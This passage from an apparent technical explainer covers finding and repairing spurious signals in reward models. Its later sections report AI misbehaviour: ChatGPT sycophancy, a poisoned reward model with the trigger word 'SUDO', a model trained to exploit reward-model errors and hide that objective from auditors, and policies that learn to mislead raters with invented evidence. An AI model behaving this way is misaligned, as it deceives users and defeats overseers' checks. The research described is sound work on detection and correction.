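|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

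DeBERTa has the familiar bias towards length, which explains its 83.7% accuracy in mathematics. When the solutions are equally long, it does no better than guessing. The edit removed the bias but did not teach the model to check calculations, so its accuracy on long solutions also fell to chance.

The four recent models have the opposite fault and penalize long solutions. AllenAI's model ranked a short correct solution above a wrong one 81.2% of the time, but a long correct solution only 56.2% of the time. The models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length. Fein and colleagues conclude that such curation can overcorrect, but this is an inference because they didn't train the same model with and without it. Few readers would prefer a wrong solution to a correct one padded to nearly three times its length, though they may well dislike the padding. The edit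 reduced the length penalty in all four models, although the change for Skywork-Llama was not statistically significant.

The edit also worked on text unlike the mathematics problems. On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and response length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For AllenAI's model, the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.44, as expected after removing a penalty on length. A developer who checked only whether the correlation fell would have judged this second edit a failure.

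Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues aimed to rule out a loss of more than 5 points, so the result is compatible with a small loss. The largest drops were about 2 points, for DeBERTa and AllenAI's model.

They also used each reward model to select the best of 64 responses to each new GSM8K question. Average best-of-N accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points. They had shown almost no correlation between length and score among responses to the same question, so there was little for the edit to correct.

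That correlation has to be measured within each prompt, because best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt. An earlier method that adjusts scores for length across all prompts cut the overall correlation on a set of general instructions from 0.32 to 0.04. The average size of the correlation within prompts was still 0.12, compared with 0.04 after the direction edit.

### Hedging and the strength of the edit

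All five models penalised hedging. When a correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, the models' accuracy in ranking it above a plainly stated wrong answer dropped by an average of 22.6 points. After the edit, the difference was under 4 points for every model.

After the edit, the reward model's preference between plain and hedged answers depended partly on whether it could answer the question. Fein and colleagues offered Skywork-Llama a plain and a hedged version of the correct answer to exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Before the edit, it nearly always chose the plain version. Afterwards, it chose the plain version on 65.4% of the questions it could answer, but on only 33.7% of those it got wrong. The model seems to have had some of the information needed to reward caution only where it is due, but a general penalty for hedging masked it.

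A full removal can also destroy useful information. In a related test, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to the answers. They then measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether the model had the answer right. For the larger Skywork-Qwen model, removing the confidence directions with α = 1 raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but α = 1.5 reduced it to 0.01. For Skywork-Llama, the correlation was 0.35 with α = 0.5 but 0.13 with α = 1. Developers therefore have to choose α for each model, using examples for which they know the right behaviour.

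### Why agreement with the user resisted removal

A developer can find some spurious signals, such as length and hedging, as separable parts of the model and remove them, but this does not work for agreement with the user.

Fein and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that a reward model answered correctly and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models then favoured the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. To remove this tendency, the researchers computed a direction from answers that agreed with the user's suggestion and answers that didn't. They tested the edited models on questions where the model would have answered correctly but the user suggested a wrong answer, so agreement was a fault, and on questions where the model would have answered wrongly but the user suggested the right answer, so agreement helped. The table gives unweighted averages over four datasets.

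| Reward model | Gives in to a wrong user, before | After | Accepts help from a right user, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% | 64.4% | 43.5% | 29.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion | 51.9% | 50.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion | 45.6% | 34.8% | 47.3% | 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 25.8% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 29.3% | 24.5% | 39.2% | 26.5% |

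Across the five models, undeserved agreement fell by about 6 points, while deserved agreement fell by about 24. For AllenAI's model on GSM8K, undeserved agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

The two-coordinate example shows why the two can be hard to separate. Suppose the first coordinate is the model's estimate of whether an answer is correct, and the second is 4 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The model's estimate is 2 for the user's answer and 3 for a rival. With weights (1, 0.5), the user's answer wins by 4 to 3. Without the agreement coordinate, the rival wins by 3 to 2. Removing that coordinate corrects the ranking if the user was wrong, but spoils it if the user was right and the model's estimate was mistaken. The hidden states are the same in both cases, so no change to the final layer could correct the ranking in one and keep it in the other.

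A real hidden state has thousands of coordinates and could contain information, such as how sure the model is, that distinguishes agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. Fein and colleagues looked for such information by training a linear classifier to make this distinction. It scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Similar classifiers for length scored between 0.84 and 1.00. After the researchers removed one direction, the length classifiers fell to between 0.51 and 0.77, so that direction held most of the information they had used, though not all of it in the smallest Skywork model.

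This evidence concerns linear classifiers on the last hidden state. A more complex classifier, or one applied to an earlier layer, might do better. But part of the difficulty would remain with any method, because agreement deserves a reward when the user is right, and removing a direction can't give the model the ability to judge whether the user is right.

Fein and colleagues also class a preference for the style of particular language models as resistant. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to text that the language model Qwen2.5-7B would have been unusually likely to write, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The classifier test is less clear here, because removing one direction brought its scores for style close to chance, much as it did for position bias, which the researchers consider treatable. The division between resistant and treatable biases therefore depends more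 on whether an edit helps without causing other harm than on the geometry of the activations.

### Looking for features nobody has named

Computing a direction requires examples of a feature that someone already suspects. A sparse autoencoder instead proposes many features at once. Movva and colleagues applied one to preference data, but researchers can also train one on a reward model's own activations. It rewrites each activation vector as

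h ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + z_M f_M,

where the f's are learned directions, the z's are their strengths in the current text and b is a constant. There are many more features than coordinates, but training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any one text. The features again start without names. Setting a feature's strength to zero and recomputing the score shows how much it matters.

Researchers tried this in 2024 on the 7-billion-parameter reward model that scored "I don't know" at −7.19. They trained autoencoders on six of its layers, with about 32,000 features in each. Removing every feature in turn would have taken a lot of compute, so they estimated the effects with an approximation and then removed the 300 most promising features one at a time. One feature was active on "I don't know", and removing it raised the score of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. Others lowered the score for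 web addresses or raised it for an exchange of thanks. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a plain answer about the capital of France raised the answer's score.

Critics asked whether one could find the same signals by reading high-scoring responses, guessing what they had in common and editing a few to check. Developers already do this, and have found strong signals such as length. The researchers replied that the list of active features would show any unintended changes in these edits, such as the loss of a final full stop. That is a reasonable use for an autoencoder, but they hadn't compared the two approaches. Removing the features they found also rarely eliminated the whole difference in score, so other parts of the model were contributing.

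### Building the score from named features

Instead of adding an autoencoder afterwards, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one into the reward model. They call the result SARM. They first trained an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama model, using the last token of each sentence so that the features would describe whole sentences. They then discarded the layers above it and computed the score directly from the features:

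r(x, y) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M.

The final step trains the feature weights w and the layers below the autoencoder on ordinary preference pairs. The version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 can be active for a given response. Each feature contributes its weight times its activation strength to the score, so a developer can see which features produced a score and change the weight of any of them.

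This transparency did not reduce accuracy. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an earlier Skywork model with almost twice as many parameters. Replacing the trained autoencoder with random starting values lowered SARM's score to 68.4. Newer reward models do much better (Skywork-Llama scored 89.4 in Fein and colleagues' tests), so it is still unclear whether a model built this way could match them.

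The feature names are the weakest part of this method. Because there were so many features, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o name them from passages where they were active. It described one positively weighted feature as concerning communication, privacy and ethical considerations. Yet one of the three passages listed for it is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Few people would consider this stock closing phrase an ethical consideration, but the feature rewards it. Another positively weighted feature covers calculations and programming in general, so it could raise the score of a wrong calculation as easily as a right one. A developer should therefore read the passages before trusting a name, and test the feature with counterfactual pairs.

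To show that the weights can steer the model, Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety-related feature. They chose the feature using a score from SAFER, a 2025 method by Li and colleagues for examining safety in reward models. According to Zhang and colleagues, this score compares how active each feature is in the preferred and rejected responses of a safety dataset. Multiplying the feature's weight by a constant raised the model's scores for preferred responses to safety prompts and hardly changed its scores for all other responses.

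Some of this follows from the formula, since a weight has no effect on responses where its feature is inactive. But the experiment also showed that the feature was active mainly where it should have been. It strengthened a wanted feature, however, and didn't remove a spurious one. SAFER's score also relies on preference labels, so a feature for stock refusals could rank highly because safe answers often contain them, and someone still has to decide whether the selected feature should have that weight.

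### Suppressing features or learning a correction

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests whether autoencoder features can help repair actual errors. The researchers started with response pairs that a reward model ranked correctly, then altered the text in one of three ways until the model reversed its preference. They had GPT-4o paraphrase the words the score was most sensitive to, or they added a warning to the better response and a phrase calling the worse one helpful and safe. For a reward model deliberately trained on poisoned data, they inserted its trigger word, "SUDO", into the prompt.

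The autoencoder made paraphrased pairs much easier to detect. Using Skywork-Llama's raw activations on HH-RLHF data, a small classifier distinguished paraphrased pairs from unaltered ones with 50.9% accuracy, about the same as guessing. With the autoencoder's features, its accuracy was 94.6%.

Repair was harder. The simpler method suppresses the features that became more active after the alterations. The other leaves the reward model as it is and adds a learned correction to its score:

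r_corrected = r + c,

where c is a weighted sum of all the features after rescaling. Training chooses the weights so that the better response wins in altered pairs and c stays close to zero for unaltered ones. The table shows the results for a Skywork model with 4 billion parameters on HH-RLHF. Before any repair, it ranked all the unaltered pairs correctly and all the altered ones wrongly, because the researchers had selected them that way, and it scored 83.0% on RewardBench 2.

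| Alteration and repair | Unaltered pairs ranked correctly | Altered pairs ranked correctly | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, features suppressed | 76.8% | 44.0% | 59.6% |
| Paraphrase, learned correction | 93.5% | 33.3% | 83.0% |
| Added phrases, features suppressed | 74.8% | 60.5% | 57.9% |
| Added phrases, learned correction | 93.9% | 95.2% | 82.6% |

Suppression seriously reduced the model's general accuracy. Some of this loss may come from the autoencoder, since the method replaces the activations with an imperfect reconstruction before suppressing anything. The learned correction avoided this loss and handled the added phrases well, but it recovered only a third of the paraphrased pairs. The researchers suggest that paraphrasing spreads small changes over many features.

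The trigger word gave the opposite result. In the poisoned model, suppression restored the right preference in 95.1% of HH-RLHF pairs, while the learned correction did so in only 21.3%. A single planted word seems to activate a few features strongly, so it is much more separable from the rest of the model than a general sensitivity to wording.

The method assumes that the human preference labels in HH-RLHF still hold after the responses are altered. That is plausible for paraphrases. But ending a response with a warning that it may be harmful or misleading arguably makes it worse, and raters might reasonably mark it down. It would be worth asking people to compare some of the altered pairs before training a correction on them.

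### Editing the scoring weights

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) again uses directions in the last hidden state, but with examples written by specialists. The method changes only the weights of the final layer. Liu and colleagues built it alongside RewardHackBench, the benchmark He and colleagues used to test their repaired models. For its legal and compliance questions, two attorneys drafted or revised the good answers. GPT-5-mini then added one flaw to each answer while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The flaws include invented authority, missing steps in an argument and the removal of appropriate caveats. When the flaw was missing caveats, one 3-billion-parameter reward model scored the good answer higher in only 21.4% of pairs.

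For each reward model, HARVE takes the three or four kinds of flaw that the model handles worst. It keeps only the training pairs in which the model scored the flawed answer higher, and averages the change in h from the good answer to the flawed one. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly would weaken the result, because there the model penalises the flaw, and an edit should not remove a deserved penalty. HARVE then combines the directions for the different flaws and edits the weights:

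w_new = w − αPw,

where Pw is the part of w that lies within the space spanned by those directions. With a single direction, this is the same as Fein and colleagues' edit.

On the flaws the method targeted, the share of good answers ranked above flawed ones rose from 62% to 86%, averaged over the listed results for eight reward models. Liu and colleagues give a somewhat smaller gain of 21.1 points in their text. The better of two fine-tuned versions of each model averaged 70%. Results for other flaws rose slightly on average but fell slightly in three models. These gains required few examples. The 784 professional pairs cover eight kinds of flaw, and a fifth of them went into training, so each direction comes from at most about 20 pairs.

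An α of 1 removes the reward for a direction, and a larger α turns the reward into a penalty. In the earlier example with w = (1, 0.5), an α of 2.5 changes the second weight to −0.75, and the answer that first scored 5 now scores 0. Liu and colleagues chose an α above 1 for all eight models, ranging from 1.10 to 2.50. A penalty is right for invented authority, which makes an answer worse. But the directions also overlapped with one that the researchers had computed from long and short answers and take to represent style more generally, so some of the penalty may fall on elaborate answers that have nothing wrong with them.

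The overlap with style doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers removed only the style direction, performance on the targeted flaws fell by an average of 0.8 points. Removing only the part of each flaw's direction that didn't overlap with style raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the complete directions raised it by 16.7. The model evidently doesn't store style and each flaw as independent parts, since the effects of removing them separately don't add up to the effect of removing them together.

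Accuracy on the hardest part of RM-Bench also rose. RM-Mistral-7B gained the most, going from 44.4% to 65.1%. Liu and colleagues considered RM-Bench results when choosing α, so this isn't an independent test.

HARVE also appears to work on sycophancy, where the simpler edit failed. The eight models ranked 63% to 86% of the sycophancy pairs correctly before the edit and 84% to 97% after it. But the more agreeable answer is the worse one in every pair, so a model that penalised all agreement would also score well. Fein and colleagues discovered the drawback of their edit only because they also tested cases where the user was right. The attorneys who wrote the good answers could write the missing pairs, in which the client is right about the law and the better answer agrees.

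## Checking a correction in the model trained on the reward

Good results on the kind of pairs that exposed a fault, such as those in HARVE's sycophancy test, don't guarantee that a policy trained on the repaired reward will behave well. A correction has succeeded if it passes four tests:

1. The spurious signal is gone on new prompts.
2. The preferences that people want the reward model to have are still there.
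3. No other unwanted feature has taken the signal's place.
4. A policy trained on the repaired reward behaves better than one trained on the original.

### What the tests require

To check that a signal is gone, a developer makes counterfactual pairs from prompts that played no part in the repair and measures the bias strength again. The result won't be exactly zero, so the developer has to decide how large a remainder is acceptable. By the earlier formula for the ideal policy, a leftover bonus b makes a feature e^(b/β) times as common, relative to an equally good alternative. To keep that factor below k, the developer needs

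b < β · ln k.

With a KL coefficient β of 0.1 and a limit of k = 1.5, b has to stay below 0.04. If the score differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, 100 pairs give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.29 points on either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of zero would be compatible with a 19-fold increase. Narrowing this margin to 0.04 points would take about 5,400 pairs. Actual training stops short of the ideal policy, so a developer might accept a larger b and check whether it matters in the trained policy.

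To check that wanted preferences survive, the developer needs prompts where the feature makes a response better, such as a tax question that needs a 600-word answer. Without them, the developer can't tell an overcorrected model from a repaired one. People should judge the response pairs for these prompts, because the aim is to match their choices, not to bring every bias strength to zero.

Reducing the weight on one unwanted feature can also increase the weight on another. Suppose the better answer in the 100 pairs is always correct, longer and divided by headings. The labels then determine only the sum of the three weights, 2.94, and training that starts with all weights at zero gives each feature 0.98. If the developer adds ties that bring the weight on length to zero, the weights on correctness and headings must add up to 2.94, and each ends at 1.47. The length bias is gone, but the reward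 for headings has grown by half. To catch this, the developer has to repeat the whole audit, including any automated search, and compare each feature's bias strength before and after the repair.

To test the policy, the developer trains the same starting model twice with the same prompts and settings, once on the original reward and once on the repaired reward. The developer then compares how often the spurious feature appears in the responses and how good the responses are. The average reward scores of the two runs are not comparable because they come from different reward models. The starting model should not already have been trained on the original reward, since a policy can keep producing the feature after it is no longer rewarded.

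### What benchmark accuracy can settle

A large drop in benchmark accuracy after a repair suggests that the repair damaged preferences the model should have kept. Accuracy dropped this way when researchers suppressed autoencoder features in a Skywork model.

A steady score is much weaker evidence that the repair worked. Suppose the spurious signal decides the order in 2% of a benchmark's 1,000 pairs. Removing it changes accuracy by at most 2 points, while the standard error at 85% accuracy is 1.1 points. Accuracy also ignores the size of the score gaps, which affects policy training. Wu found that standard metrics fail to reveal corrupted labels.

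Benchmarks are also limited because their responses are fixed, while a policy generates new ones that drift towards whatever the reward overvalues. The simulated feeding robot failed in this way, even though its reward model had ranked nearly every test pair correctly.

### OpenAI's creature metaphors

OpenAI had to correct a spurious signal after it had affected a widely used assistant. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors with GPT-5.1. After that model launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to investigate its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the investigation. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the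 use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI noticed that they were concentrated among users who had selected a personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt asked for a playful and unapologetically nerdy mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high with this personality as without it.

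To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it favoured the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI doesn't state whether this reward came from a model trained on human comparisons, but the fault is of the same kind, since the developers wanted playfulness and the reward also favoured particular words that accompanied it.

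Comparing outputs for the same task rules out differences between tasks, but the outputs can still differ in other ways. Those that mentioned goblins may have scored higher partly because their tone was more playful. Scoring a counterfactual pair that changed only "little goblin" to "little glitch" would have separated the effect of the word from the effect of the tone, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

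The reward applied only to responses written with the Nerdy prompt, yet the habit also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, which suggests that the habit transferred from the personality training. As the rewarded words became more common in the model's responses, some of those responses entered the supervised fine-tuning data, and training on them could make the words more common still. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. The model had also developed a habit of mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

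OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. When employees noticed this while testing the model in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which rules out mentions of creatures such as goblins and pigeons, or any other animal, unless clearly relevant to the user's query.

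### How far the creature correction passes

OpenAI's account doesn't show whether the correction worked. Mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking in mid-March, but OpenAI attributes this to retiring the personality. That removed the prompt that most often led to goblins but did not change the model. OpenAI reports no results from a model trained from the start without the faulty reward and on filtered data, which it would need to show that the signal is gone.

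The reward was meant to encourage playful answers, so removing it put that wanted behaviour at risk, although this mattered less once the personality was gone. Filtering by word can also delete sensible text, such as an answer about pond life that mentions frogs. Reading the examples before filtering, as someone at OpenAI evidently did for frogs, reduces this risk.

Filtering by a list of words can also miss substitutes. If the reward favoured whimsical metaphors in general, a filter for goblins and trolls would leave wizards in the data. Some traits may even spread without any telltale words. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to produce material such as syllables or numbers, using scores from judges whose traits involved different animals, such as a sloth or a lemur. In 18 of 24 combinations of model, material and trait, the trained model acquired the judge's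 trait, but words implying an animal appeared during training in only one of those 18. Removing the part of the reward that differed between the judges stopped the transfer.

Those traits were artificial, and OpenAI's account doesn't indicate that its goblins spread this way. But the result is a reason to remove the faulty reward itself, as OpenAI did, and not only the words it favoured.

The evidence about the policy is the weakest. The prompt instruction may have made GPT-5.5 more pleasant to use in Codex, but OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for people who want the creatures back. The policy still has the habit if deleting a few lines from the prompt can restore it.

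### The GPT-4o rollback

Goblins were easy to spot because the word is rare, but flattery is harder to catch because the people who receive it may like it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

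The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about users, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the sycophancy worse.

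Changing the weights of two rewards can make the combined reward favor flattery, even if neither reward has a new fault. Suppose the primary reward subtracts 1 point for a flattering answer, while user ratings add 1.5 points. If the primary reward has a weight of 80% and the ratings 20%, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5 points. With equal weights, flattery raises it by 0.25 points. An audit of the primary reward would find nothing new, so the developer has to test the combined reward that the policy is trained on. OpenAI had tested its changes separately, and each had looked beneficial.

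The company had also run several checks on the updated model before release.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Evaluations on fixed datasets | Generally good, but none tracked sycophancy for deployment decisions |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

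OpenAI released the update because users responded positively to it, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test had the same weakness as the new reward, since both relied on what users liked. Flattery that earned thumbs-up ratings during training would also earn them in the test. The expert testers had a different basis for their doubts because they knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

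By Sunday, 27 April, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night as a quick mitigation and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. Rolling back avoids the need for an immediate repair, but it's possible only if the developer has kept a version that wasn't trained on the faulty reward. It also doesn't correct the reward for the next update.

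In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, change its training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, and let more users try models before deployment. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target than an immediate thumbs-up, though a user could remain satisfied with an assistant that never disagrees.

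In the second post, published on 2 May, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. These changes address the policy test directly, but neither post includes measurements of sycophancy before and after the rollback.

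### A policy trained to exploit reward errors

Testing a policy only for the features that its reward favoured would not be enough for a model that researchers at Anthropic built in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues made up 52 errors for reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents, many citing a fictional Oxford study, that presented these errors as real. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the model exploit 47 of the errors, and left out training examples that gave it a chance to exploit the other five.

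The model also began to exploit the five held-out errors, as well as errors it first encountered in a prompt. In one test, the researchers gave it several news articles, including one reporting that reward models favored code blocks, and asked about an unrelated article on solar panels. The model put part of its answer in a needless code block. It followed a stated preference more often when the articles attributed it to reward models than when they attributed it to other groups, such as mathematicians. Marks and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly. A model trained without the synthetic documents exploited the errors much less.

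They also trained the model to conceal this objective when questioned, then asked four teams who knew nothing about its training to investigate it. To succeed, a team had to attribute the model's odd behaviour to its knowledge of reward model errors and identify more than 90% of those errors.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours until the key discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 |
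| 2 | Model weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 31 |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, but no autoencoders | 10 |
| 4 | Only the ability to send prompts and read replies | No discovery after more than 70 |

The first three teams succeeded by finding the synthetic documents, which were about 450 (0.01%) of the 4.5 million sequences in the corpus. One researcher in the first team entered a sentence about an AI model with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which autoencoder features it activated. One of those features was also active on documents about reward model errors. The third team wrote the opening of a supposedly private note for the model to continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models, which gave the team words to search for in the data. The fourth team found less than 15% of the behaviours and never identified their cause.

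Sparse autoencoders may not have been necessary for this result. Marks and colleagues later ran an ordinary semantic search using the first team's sentence, and the 20th closest match was one of the synthetic documents. The game was also easier than a real audit in one important way, because the documents stated the errors outright. In practice, a model's objective may come from many ordinary examples, none of which describes it. The times are a poor guide to which technique works best, because there were only four teams and they differed in size and in the hours they spent.

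For a developer who has repaired a reward model, the generalisation result matters more than the times. A policy like this one might stop adding chocolate to recipes once doing so no longer earned a reward, but still exploit the next reward model error it learned about. The developer should therefore look for unwanted features that training never rewarded. The fourth team's failure also suggests that questioning a policy is an unreliable way to find out whether the old reward still influences it.

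In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with a larger open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used the same synthetic documents but replaced the reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation on pairs of responses, one exploiting many errors and the other few. The new model also exploited held-out errors. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring responses did not, perhaps because imperfect filtering left in examples that taught it to avoid those errors.

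Concealment was more effective in the replication. In the original study, the model revealed information about the errors in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when it completed a description of the assistant. In the Llama model, both rates were nearly zero after training to resist attempts to make it reveal the errors. One autoencoder feature was active when the model exploited errors, for example by adding a film recommendation or needless decimal places. However, in the original Llama model the feature was active mainly on technical and scientific text, and Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test whether auditors would have recognised what it meant.

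The result for new errors described in a prompt was also weaker. The Llama model exploited these errors only slightly more often when the articles attributed them to reward models rather than to other groups, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. Two models have now exploited held-out errors, but there is less evidence of a general objective that extends to any error a model reads about. Both models were trained in ways designed to create the problem, so the results don't measure how often it arises by accident.

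### Can human ratings be the final check?

When people compare the old and new policies at the end, the new policy can get higher ratings either by giving better answers or by making its mistakes harder to notice.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for the second possibility. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with either a reward model based on Arena votes or one based on human judgements of similar arguments. In the other task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward if the programs passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

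Thirty-five people judged the answers and ten students judged the programs. The raters could consult the passage or run the program, but had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. The table shows how the results changed with training, in percentage points.

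| Task and reward | Outputs that raters approved | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 | +7.4 | +23.5 |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | +15.6 | +24.1 |
| Programming | +14.3 | +14.4 | +18.3 |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. On the questions, they learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming task, they wrote less readable code that could pass the raters' tests but fail others. Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of a standard training pipeline.

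Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. When they examined the code for the question task, they found that the reward models scored each argument without seeing the passage, so they could not check whether it was right. The policy saw only the first 482 tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000. In 86% to 88% of cases, according to GPT-4o, the shortened text lacked the information needed to answer the question. Without that information, a policy can seldom learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

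They then gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. When the reward came from Arena votes, accuracy rose above 70% during training and the reward hacking disappeared. When they removed most of the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The missing text explains why the policy didn't learn to answer correctly, but the original reward hacking must also have depended on the older model or its prompt.

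Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters, retrain with the other question reward or rerun the programming experiment. They found that the programming setup had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. In a reply published with the criticism, the original researchers said that cutting text short is common in training software, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time can't check long documents either.

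The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such policies. It matters less for using ratings as a final check, because the raters had the passage and still approved far more of the wrong answers after training. Their approval was a poor measure of whether the policy had improved, whatever made it persuasive. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, and that optimising for users' ratings has had this effect in deployed systems.

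The experiment also suggests how to make ratings more useful. Groups of three to five people with no time limit worked out the correct answers to its questions, so the correct answers as well as the mistakes came from human judgement. A developer can have a small group carefully work out the right answers, then mix outputs known to be wrong into those that ordinary raters see. The approval rate for these wrong outputs should not rise after the repair. An 80% chance of detecting an increase from 45% to 55% would require about 390 wrong outputs from each policy.

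Raters can check some consequences of flattery against known answers, though not flattery itself. If a user makes a false claim, raters who know it is false can record whether the policy corrected it, regardless of which response they liked more. As in tests of the reward model, some users should make true claims.
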